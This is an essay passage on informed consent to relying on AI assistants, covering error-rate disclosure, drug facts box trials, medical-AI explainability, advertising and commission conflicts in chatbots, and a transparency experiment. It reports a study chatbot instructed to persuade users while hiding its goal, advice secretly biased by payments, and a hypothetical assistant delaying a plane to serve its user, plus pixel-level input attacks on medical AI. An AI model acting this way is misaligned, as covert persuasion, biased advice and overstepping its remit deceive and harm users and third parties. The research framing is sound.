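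The error rate she can accept also depends on her alternatives, and may be lower when the pharmacy is open than when it is closed. Suppose she can ring a pharmacist who is always right, and the time and trouble of calling count as 3. Checking is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, and relying on the assistant unchecked is better only if its error rate is below 3%. In general, if the time and trouble of checking count as c and checking is worth doing at all, the threshold falls to c/(B + L).

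The formula also leaves out several things a user may reasonably care about. She may not know p, and perhaps nobody does. If the company has tested common pairs of drugs but not hers, that is worth knowing. She may also care about more than outcomes, such as whether sellers' commissions decided the order of a list. B and L cover only her own gains and losses, but other people bear part of the harm, without having agreed to anything, if the assistant sends her doctor a wrong list of her medicines or emails a friend's private news to the wrong person.

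### The mental models approach

Even a short list of material facts may be longer than users want to read, and they will already know some of it. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, argue that a message about risk should focus on what people need to know but don't already. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then have colleagues approve the draft. If the audience misunderstands the message, the communicators may blame the audience's intelligence.

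Their alternative begins with an expert model, a diagram that specialists draw of the factors affecting a decision's outcome, with arrows showing which influence which. For the painkiller question, the diagram might include how many medicines the user takes, whether she has mentioned them all, how often the assistant is wrong about such combinations, and whether she checks its answer.

Researchers then interview people like those who will face the decision. They ask open-ended questions so that people can describe the risk in their own words and bring up things the experts never thought of. *Risk Communication*, the book that contains this chapter, follows the interviews with structured questionnaires, which can show how common each belief is.

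Next the researchers compare the two pictures and look for gaps that affect the decision. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff give two examples in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, people assumed that it contaminated a home permanently, like toxic waste, but the problem is fairly easy to fix. In Kenya, the gap was in the experts' model, because they did not know why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses. Consumers were afraid of the chemicals and didn't want to buy the birds.

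The researchers write the message only after these steps. It should correct the important mistakes and fill the important gaps. They then test it on members of the audience, who say whatever comes to mind as they read. This shows where readers are confused, where they interpret a sentence differently than intended, and what they looked for and couldn't find. The researchers revise the message and test it again.

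Interviewers might find that users think an AI assistant looks up every drug in an official database, or that it always says when it is unsure. If those beliefs are false, correcting them would probably help more than another reminder that AI can make mistakes.

The method fits radon better than a general assistant, because a homeowner with radon faces one hazard and fairly few choices. Medicines, shopping and email would each need their own diagram and interviews, and an update to the assistant could make a diagram outdated. If a company's engineers draw the diagram, they may include every technical source of error but leave out the commission. Still, a few dozen interviews on each of the riskier subjects would cost a large AI company very little.

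### The drug facts box trials

The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, the best-known attempt to give consumers the material facts briefly. This one-page table shows how often various good and bad outcomes happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, contrast it with an advertisement claiming that the cholesterol drug Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". In absolute terms, the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years.

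Schwartz and Woloshin, with their colleague Gilbert Welch, tested drug facts boxes in two randomised trials published in 2009. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes the first, in which 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with made-up names but real data. One drug worked much better than the other. The advertisements came with facts boxes for 109 people and with the standard small print about risks and side effects for the other 122. In the facts box group, 70% correctly said that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the others. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, 68% of the facts box group said they would choose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others.

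The second trial, which had 219 participants according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, used a statin and another drug for preventing heart disease. Of the people who saw facts boxes, 72% correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are very large, but Brick and colleagues make the fair objection that in most such studies the comparison group saw different information, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the table and how much from its contents. Their own trial held the contents constant, and the table's advantage in comprehension was about ten percentage points. Schwartz and Woloshin also held shares in Informulary, a company they had co-founded to produce such boxes.

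The objection matters less than it might seem for AI notices because the usual notice gives no error rates, much as the drug advertisements gave no figures on benefit. The useful comparison is therefore between having the numbers and not having them. The trials suggest that ordinary people can use such numbers. Still, about a third of the facts box group chose the worse heartburn drug, and choosing between two drugs on paper is easier than judging an assistant that does many different things.

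A sentence explaining why a number matters can also help. In a later trial, Schwartz and Woloshin offered 2,944 people a choice between a drug that prevented heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Among people given a brief explanation of the difference, 71% chose the first drug, compared with 59% of those who weren't.

### Saying what to do, and saying it too often

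A warning tells people about a danger, while efficacy information tells them what they can do about it and that doing so will help. According to the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, people first consider whether the threat is serious and applies to them, then whether they can do anything about it. People who see a threat tend to deal with the danger if they also see a workable remedy. Otherwise, they tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

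Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers that found frightening messages were generally effective, and more so when they included efficacy information. The radon study suggests why this might be, since a leaflet about the dangers of radon is of little use to a homeowner who thinks radon is permanent.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" contains no efficacy information. "Before you combine medicines, ring a pharmacist or read the section on interactions in the leaflet" is also short, and it tells the user how to check the assistant's answer. Checking then takes less effort, because she doesn't have to work out how to do it, so it becomes worth doing at a lower error rate.

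Even a good warning loses its effect with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to study people who saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Their attention declined, and recovered at least partially between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions phone apps requested. Changing the look of the warnings slowed the decline in both experiments.

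Users have some reason to ignore a warning that appears under every answer, since they lose little by doing so. Changing its typeface wouldn't give them more reason to read it. Showing it only where errors are common or serious would make it more informative.

### Does mandatory disclosure usually fail?

The facts box trials and the Theta experiment presented the information to people who had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, people have many other demands on their attention, and two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider, focus their criticism of mandated disclosure on this problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they suggest that mandated disclosure may be both the most common and the least successful regulatory method in American law.

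In one study of medical consultations, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision-making. A software company put a clause in its licence promising $1,000 to anyone who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. In another study, researchers tried to teach patients how their health plans' payments to doctors created conflicts of interest. They posted the information to patients, then telephoned to repeat it and quiz them. The patients learned a good deal, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly.

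Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that failure is built into mandated disclosure because so many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them honestly, and people must notice, understand and use them. If there were five such steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. They also describe an "accumulation problem", in which each notice may be reasonable by itself but nobody can read them all. Chris, their fictional example, reads every disclosure he meets, starting with the warnings on his daily medication, and has no time left for his newspaper. They argue that mandated disclosure can also do harm by taking the place of better regulation.

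They say they are criticizing the standard disclosure required by law, and they accept that information sometimes helps people decide. Their critics mostly accept the examples but dispute the general conclusion. An essay in The Regulatory Review cites energy-efficiency labels, fuel economy figures for cars and companies' audited accounts as disclosures that seem to work, but it offers no trial data. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, argues against any presumption for or against disclosure and wants researchers to test which disclosures work. This seems right. The evidence that disclosures usually fail is strong, particularly for long documents that people encounter while trying to do something else. The facts box trials are good evidence that disclosures can work once people are looking at the page, but they don't show how to get people to look.

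Bubb also points out that some disclosures aim to influence people's intuitive reactions without teaching them anything. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet may stop someone from smoking even if she learns nothing new from it. That could be good policy, but a better decision reached this way is not evidence of informed consent.

Another reply is that disclosure can change how companies behave. *Disclosure as Distribution* argues that falling short of complete success isn't the same as failing, and refers to these effects on sellers, which the legal scholar Richard Craswell calls "dynamic" benefits. A company that had to publish its error rate on drug interactions might work harder to reduce it, if only because journalists and competitors would read the figure. Our user would then be safer even if she never saw the notice, but she would know no more than before about the risk she was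 taking.

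## Is it enough to know what the system does and how often it fails?

A drug facts box lists what a drug does and how often it causes harm, but not its chemistry. Some philosophers think similar information is enough for AI, and that someone can consent to relying on a system if she knows what it does and how often it fails. They are largely right about systems that do one job, but a general assistant is a harder case.

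### The comparison with drugs

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. One camp follows the philosopher Alex London, who puts accuracy above explanations, and the other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability added to the traditional principles of medical ethics.

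The first camp argues that users can consent to relying on an AI system without knowing how it works, just as patients can consent to taking aspirin without knowing how it works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, though nobody is sure why it helps. Many AI systems are similarly opaque, since even their makers can't trace why they gave a particular answer. But researchers can still test an opaque system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. On this view, a user who knows how often the system fails is in much the same position as a patient on lithium, so her consent should be just as good.

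Like AI systems, doctors cannot always explain how they reach a conclusion. An eye specialist may recognise a diseased retina at a glance but be unable to say exactly which features led to the diagnosis. The patient can still give valid consent to treatment, because the specialist can tell her what the condition is, what the options are and what will probably happen if she does nothing. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often diagnose illnesses with no known cause, or reach a diagnosis only by ruling out the others. They found nobody worrying about informed consent in those cases, and suspect a double standard.

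A plausible explanation can even do harm if people prefer it to evidence. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. A patient who had heard the theory would have felt well informed, but survival rates after each operation would have helped her far more.

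One objection is that drug trials are a better guide to ordinary use than AI tests are. An example in the review is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the system's quality and training data, which an explanation of its outputs wouldn't solve. That seems right, but it also means that an error rate is informative only if users know where and on whom the developers measured it.

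### What the numbers let each user decide

Suppose a company offers a symptom checker. Users describe one particular symptom, and it either sends them to a doctor or reassures them. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 users, 20 have a serious condition.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a doctor | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Reassured | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

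The company could truthfully say that the checker is 90% accurate, since it advised 900 of the 1,000 correctly. But a checker that reassured everyone would be 98% accurate and miss all 20 serious cases. The company could also say that the checker catches 90% of serious cases. A user told to see a doctor might then think she has a 90% chance of being seriously ill, when her chance is about 16%, because only 18 of the 116 people sent to a doctor are seriously ill.

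To get that figure from percentages, she would need Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

The table shows the same answer using counts. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies because they all refer to one group of people, rather than being percentages of different groups.

Before using the checker, a user with this symptom has a 1 in 50 chance of being seriously ill. If the checker recommends seeing a doctor, her chance rises to about 1 in 6, which is a good reason to make an appointment but not to panic. If it reassures her, her chance falls to 1 in 442.

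Whether she should then stay at home depends on how much time and money a visit takes and how much an early diagnosis would help. Suppose that time and money count as 1, and catching the condition early is worth V. If the doctor always catches it, a visit is worthwhile when her chance of being ill times V is more than 1. So V must exceed 50 if she hasn't used the checker, about 6.4 if it has sent her to a doctor, and 442 if it has reassured her.

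A user with V = 200 would have seen a doctor anyway, and the checker can save her the trip. One with V = 20 would have stayed at home, and the checker can give her a reason to go. If V is 1,000, perhaps because the condition kills within days, she should see a doctor whatever the checker says. Users can work all this out without knowing how the checker works internally.

The numbers also depend on a choice by the designers. A more cautious setting might send 19 of the ill users to a doctor, along with 300 healthy ones. Neither setting is more correct, because the choice depends on how one weighs a missed illness against needless worry. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured the treatments likely to keep a patient alive longest, although some patients care more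 about their quality of life in the time they have left. A success rate for such a system would be of limited use to those patients unless they also knew what counted as success.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a good track record is enough to justify believing an opaque system's result, but not acting on it, because the doctor and patient still have to decide what is desirable. A user giving consent is supposed to apply her own values to the performance figures, so it is hardly a defect that the figures leave that decision to her.

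### Dangers that an average can hide

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors who use opaque AI should sometimes warn patients about three dangers. Kiener's test for when to warn is much like the one in *Montgomery*.

The first danger is an input attack, in which someone tampers with the system's input data. By changing a few pixels of a scan, an attacker can make the system classify harmless tissue as cancer with more than 99% confidence. People can't see the change, and the system is untouched. Some American courts have required doctors to disclose only risks that are inherent in a procedure, which would seem to exclude crimes by outsiders. Kiener replies that the vulnerability to these attacks is inherent, because a system has it even when working perfectly.

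The second danger is bias. Older women having a heart attack often have unusual symptoms, and doctors sometimes miss the diagnosis. A system that learns from those doctors' records may miss it too. Suppose that 100 of the symptom checker's 1,000 users were older women, that 4 of them were ill, and that both of the missed cases were among these 4. If the checker reassured 88 of the 100, then 2 of those 88 were ill, or 1 in 44. An older woman who relied on the overall figure of 1 in 442 would underestimate her risk tenfold.

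Kiener argues that doctors should tell patients about the risk of bias in AI, even though nobody expects them to announce their own biases. He gives two reasons. First, patients already know that doctors have prejudices but tend to think that machines don't, so saying nothing about AI leaves a false belief in place. Second, a patient harmed by a doctor's own prejudice can blame the doctor, but if she validly consents to a procedure that uses AI, she takes on the risk of the system's bias herself, so she ought to know about it.

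The third danger is that a patient may not fit the system's assumptions. Researchers found that a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a doctor who relied on that rating to send asthmatics home could have killed some of them. The symptom checker might have a similar flaw. If the company reported that very few reassured users came to harm, this might be because many of them saw a doctor anyway.

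Doctors don't normally have to warn patients that the research behind a risk estimate may be wrong. Kiener accepts this but thinks AI predictions are different because they are personalised. Telling a patient that an estimate is tailored to her makes it sound more trustworthy, so a doctor who says this should also tell her how the tailoring can fail.

All three dangers concern when and for whom a system fails. A patient can understand them while knowing very little about how the system works internally, so Kiener's argument mostly supports a fuller functional explanation. It also shows that a single error rate is not enough.

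### How much detail a patient needs

Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, divide what a doctor could tell a patient into four levels:

- Disclosure: an AI system was used.
- Intelligibility: how AI systems work in general, with their general risks and benefits.
- Interpretability: how this particular system works, including what it can detect and what data it learned from.
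- Explainability: why it gave this result for this patient.

They think doctors always owe patients the first level. Beyond that, doctors should be guided by what the patient wants to know, and offer more when the decision is invasive, hard to reverse or likely to reduce her quality of life. If a system finds lung cancer on an X-ray and the next step is surgery or chemotherapy, they recommend all four levels. If a system only estimates age from an X-ray, the first level is enough.

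It makes sense to offer more information when more is at stake, but the order of the levels is awkward for consent. The third level covers accuracy, the method of testing and the groups for whom a system works badly. A patient who stops at the second may have learned how machine learning works without learning how often this system misses a tumour. Ursin and colleagues show why the third level matters with the example of a system that recognises fifteen diseases, which is no use to a patient who has a sixteenth. Patients need to know about such limits whether or not they are curious about AI.

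Their fourth level also needs a better justification than high stakes. A patient facing chemotherapy has every reason to want good evidence that the system is right about patients like her. That doesn't mean she also needs to know which part of the X-ray decided the result, although her doctor might.

### Warn people or fix the system?

Hatherley rejects the idea that doctors are obliged to tell patients when they use AI, and argues that some of the dangers are exaggerated. Input attacks are more likely to serve insurance fraud than to harm patients, and simple detectors catch them well. Nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has shut down operating theatres.

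Hatherley's main argument is that asking patients to accept real dangers shifts responsibility away from the people who could have reduced them. If a system works badly in new settings or for certain groups, the hospital should restrict its role or not use it. Developers and hospitals can audit a system for bias, monitor it after release, and run it silently beforehand, comparing its output with normal care without acting on it. Hatherley worries that disclosure would become a "buffer" against accountability, since a hospital that had warned everybody could claim to have done its duty.

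Spector-Bagdady and London raised much the same objection to using consent as a substitute for safety. It is persuasive about faults that someone could fix, but less so about the errors that remain afterwards. The symptom checker may be as good as anyone can make it and still miss 2 of the 20 serious cases. The only sure way to miss none is to send everybody to a doctor, which would make the checker pointless. Somebody has to decide whether a 1 in 442 chance is acceptable, and the user seems the right person.

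Hatherley also explicitly limits the argument to systems that advise clinicians and are "locked", meaning they stop learning before regulators assess them. A clinician can overrule such a system or notice that it doesn't suit the patient. Someone who uses a symptom checker at home has to do this herself.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, offer a reasonable way to combine the two views. They would have hospitals judge opaque systems by the risk of introducing them, without requiring anyone to be able to explain their outputs. Riskier systems need more human oversight and better evidence. If patients deal with a system directly, the hospital should also tell them how confident it is in the system and let them refuse its use. If patients never deal with it, the hospital can introduce it without asking them.

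Their method for scoring risk is less convincing. They multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of both estimates, so that a poorly understood danger counts for more. But they use the same formula for benefits. Taken literally, this would make a doubtful benefit count for more than a proven one of the same size.

Still, a system should first be safe enough to offer, and then users should be told about the remaining risks. For a checker with one job, a table like the one above, with separate figures for higher-risk groups, would probably give users enough information about its errors.

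### Assistants with no single job

The table was possible because the checker has one purpose, a known group of users and two possible answers. An assistant that handles medicines, shopping and email has none of these. No single error rate covers everything it does, and its maker can't predict everything people will ask. Regulators of medical devices usually assess a product for an intended use. Allen and colleagues report that by October 2023 the US regulator had approved 692 devices that use AI, none of which relied purely on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

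Companies and researchers usually describe general systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI, for example, says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and organise a calendar, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. This is a kind of functional explanation, and it is useful for comparing models. But our user wants to know whether to let an assistant order her blood pressure monitor, and she can't tell from the score what a failure would look like. If the assistant gave up and said so, it would waste a few minutes of her time, but ordering six monitors would be much worse. She also can't learn much from an average score about the rare cases in which an AI agent does something seriously harmful.

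A system's performance also varies by task. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on their own benchmark but judged it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, so a person choosing an assistant for household questions would learn little from the ranking.

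Users also need to know how the alternative performs. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system's accuracy hardly changed, but its lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33. A patient choosing between the system and a physician needs to know how accurate each is on her kind of case. She should also know that the system could order tests, which a chatbot usually can't do for someone describing her symptoms at home.

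Tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the test, and many benchmarks are designed to compare new models with older ones, not with people. To get closer to real work, Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

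*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models it covered met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. Someone who had read only the index would have thought it hardly mattered which she chose. These are one organisation's tasks, so the gap might be smaller or reversed for questions about medicines, and she would need a test on such questions to find out.

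Figures also go out of date quickly. A month earlier, Hong and colleagues had reported an average of 65% for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, one update brought a large improvement and the other brought none. Those updates had new names, but a company can also adjust a model or its instructions without telling anyone. A user who had carefully read the old error rate would then be relying on a system that nobody had described to her. A locked medical device has less of this problem, although its performance can still decline as the patients change.

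Functional explanation can still be useful for general assistants. A company could test its assistant on the most dangerous common uses, such as questions about combining medicines, publish the failure rate for each with the date and version, and repeat the tests after every significant change. For most other uses, an honest company would have to tell users that nobody has measured how well the assistant does.

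### "AI can make mistakes"

The usual warning, "AI can make mistakes", is about the shortest functional explanation a company could write. It gives no error rate, task or advice. Suppose a worse symptom checker missed 10 of the 20 serious cases instead of 2, and raised the same number of false alarms. A reassured user's chance of being ill would then be about 1 in 89, not 1 in 442. The user with V = 200 should stay at home if the better checker reassures her and see a doctor if the worse one does. The warning is equally true of both checkers, so it can't help her decide whether to see a doctor.

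The line has some value. If Kiener is right that people tend to think machines are free of human failings, it corrects that mistake, at least the first time someone reads it. Unlike any error rate, it also applies to every task and stays true after every update, but only because it is so vague that almost nothing could make it false.

The line is a particularly weak basis for saying that users have accepted a risk, since it hardly tells them what the risk is. Hatherley's worry about a buffer also seems most justified here, because the line is easy to print and puts no pressure on the company to improve anything.

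A better notice for the symptom checker need not be much longer:

> In our tests, this checker missed 2 of every 20 serious cases. If it reassures you but the symptom gets worse or lasts more than three days, see a doctor.

Those two sentences give the rate, the task and the advice, but not the reason the checker also sends 98 healthy people to a doctor. The company might have designed it to be cautious, or a chain of clinics might be paying the company for each referral.

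## When is it enough to know whose interests the system serves?

If a doctor were taking money from those clinics, her patients would have a right to know, at least in California, where a case about a man's spleen established that right.

### A doctor's interest in his patient's cells

John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. His doctor, David Golde, told him that he had reason to fear for his life and should have his spleen removed, and Moore signed the consent form. According to Moore's complaint, Golde knew that cells like Moore's could be commercially valuable, and arranged before the operation to send parts of the spleen to a research unit. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm because he believed his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line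 from Moore's cells, and the university applied for a patent on it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose personal interests, whether research or financial, that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's medical judgment. The case had not gone to trial, so the court assumed Moore's allegations were true and decided only that he could sue over them.

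The judges reasoned that a doctor is supposed to weigh a treatment's benefits to the patient against its risks to the patient. A doctor who also considers his own research may be tempted to order a test that does the patient little or no good. Golde argued that research on tissue he had already removed could not affect Moore's medical interests. The judges agreed that this was true if a doctor thought of the research only after removing the tissue. But a doctor who already has plans for the tissue might let them influence his recommendation, perhaps unconsciously, and a reasonable patient would want to know that. By the same reasoning, a commission is material to our user even if it didn't change the order of her list of monitors, because it could have.

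The judges admitted that hearing about a doctor's finances might distract patients from their health, but they let patients decide what matters to them.

*Moore* doesn't show that knowing whose interests are served is enough. A doctor must disclose those interests as well as the risks, so if Golde had told Moore all about the patent but nothing about the dangers of the operation, Moore's consent would still have been defective. Like *Canterbury*, the ruling also rests partly on a doctor's special duty to patients, so it may not apply to a software company.

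### Loyal software

Aguirre and colleagues want AI systems to meet a standard like the one we expect of doctors and lawyers. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts users' interests first. In principle software could be more loyal than any professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. The conflicts come from the people who build it and pay for it, and they have several ways in:

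- Advertising: sellers pay to appear next to the answers, or conceivably inside them.
- Commissions: the company earns money when a user buys what the assistant recommends.
- Engagement targets: a company that earns more when people use its product more may train or instruct the system to keep them talking.
- The deployer's instructions: a shop or a political campaign can build a chatbot on another company's model and give it orders that users don't see.
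- Data collection: personal details are valuable, so an assistant may ask for more of them than the task needs.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that designers first remove clear conflicts of interest and then prominently disclose the rest. They also recommend letting users or auditors see the system's goals, and preferably letting users adjust them. They don't think disclosure alone would be enough, because they expect that if the law only required companies to declare their conflicts, the declarations would either disappear into terms of use or become so common that everyone dismissed them, as people do with privacy notices in Europe.

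Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally double-books dinner with his wife and dinner with a visiting secretary-general, and his devoted assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. The man might know exactly whose interests the assistant serves and still be surprised by what it did.

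### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the advertising system, which covered 89 countries, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

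OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what those users see. Ads appear for logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the more expensive ones. They carry a "sponsored" label and sit apart from the answer. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked an ad but don't get the chats. Users can find out why they are seeing a particular ad, and those on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company says ads do not influence the answers.

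This is a fairly good incentive-level explanation. Users learn who pays, can see which material is paid for, and have a way to avoid it. But they cannot check whether the answers are unaffected, and the label covers only one of the channels above. A company that shows ads beside conversations also has a reason to want longer conversations, and no label would mark an answer that kept someone chatting. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which could mean that users understood the arrangement and believed it, or that they hadn't given it much thought.

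Explanations of incentives can go out of date, just as error rates can. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would first show the most relevant one. In October, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described a system in which a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction for the ad space. Auctions usually take account of what each advertiser will pay, so a user who remembered the February explanation might not realize that bids may now affect which ad appears.

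The February rules also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health. Our user would probably see no ads beside her question about painkillers, but a question about blood pressure monitors could count as health or as shopping. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions WeightWatchers as an advertiser, so the rules evidently don't exclude every health-related business.

Some companies compete on not having ads. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials about its decision to keep ads out of conversations with its assistant, Claude. That decision rules out one kind of conflict of interest, but Anthropic still earns money when people use Claude, so users can't conclude that the company has no interests of its own.

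### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose that two blood pressure monitors, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one for our user. A loyal adviser identifies the better monitor 90% of the time. Then A's seller pays the adviser to switch half of its B recommendations to A. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | A is better | B is better | Total | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
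| Told to buy A | 475 | 275 | 750 | 63% |
| Told to buy B | 25 | 225 | 250 | 90% |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 70% |

Without the payment, the adviser would have recommended A to 450 of the users for whom A is better and to 50 of the others. The payment adds 25 to the first group and 225 to the second. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The adviser recommends A in 95% of the cases where A is better and 55% of the cases where B is better, so the chance that a recommendation of A is right is

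(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.475 / 0.75 ≈ 0.63

The payment removes half of the recommendations of B whether or not they are right, so those that remain are as reliable as before. A user who knows about the payment can therefore keep trusting the adviser when it recommends B and be careful when it recommends A. With only a vague warning that advice may be biased, she would not know which recommendation to doubt. She might ignore the warning and trust both, or take it seriously and reject the good advice along with the bad.

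Knowing about the payment doesn't always change what she should do. If she has to buy one of the two monitors tonight and has no other information, she should still buy A when the adviser recommends it, since A has a 63% chance of being the right one and B has a 37% chance. Her overall chance of getting the right monitor is 70% whether or not she knows about the payment.

Knowing about the payment becomes valuable once she has other options. Suppose the right monitor is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth −20, and using the pharmacy's machine instead is worth 0. If she believes that a recommendation of A is right 90% of the time, buying A seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. At the true figure of 63%, it is worth about −1, so she shouldn't buy on that recommendation alone. Suppose also that a consumer magazine's tests would tell her for certain which monitor is better. If she trusts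 the adviser, looking up the tests is worthwhile only if the time and money count as less than 3. If she knows about the payment, that limit rises to 10.

She also needs some idea of how strong the bias is. If the adviser switches a fraction s of its B recommendations, a recommendation of A is right with probability

(0.9 + 0.1s) / (1 + s)

A recommendation of A has an 83% chance of being right if the adviser switches one in ten of its other recommendations to A, and a 50% chance if it switches all of them. With the values above, she should stop buying on A recommendations once the adviser switches more than about two in five. She can learn from "We may earn a commission" which way the advice leans, but not how often the adviser switches, so the chance that the recommendation is right could be anywhere between 50% and 90%.

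### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

Few people will do this arithmetic, so we need an experiment to find out whether knowing the incentives helps them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot in late July. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a particular position using facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six turns.

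The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a prominent card saying that the content was AI-generated, followed by a banner that stayed on screen during the chat. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. All three groups used the same chatbot, which had no information about which group a person was in.

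Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. The label's effect was statistically equivalent to zero, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Compared with the label alone, adding the instructions reduced the increase by 6.8 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

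Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. The label added nothing to what they already knew, since at least 98% of each group, including people who saw no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% thought they remembered one.

People who saw the instructions argued back more and thought the conversation was more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label.

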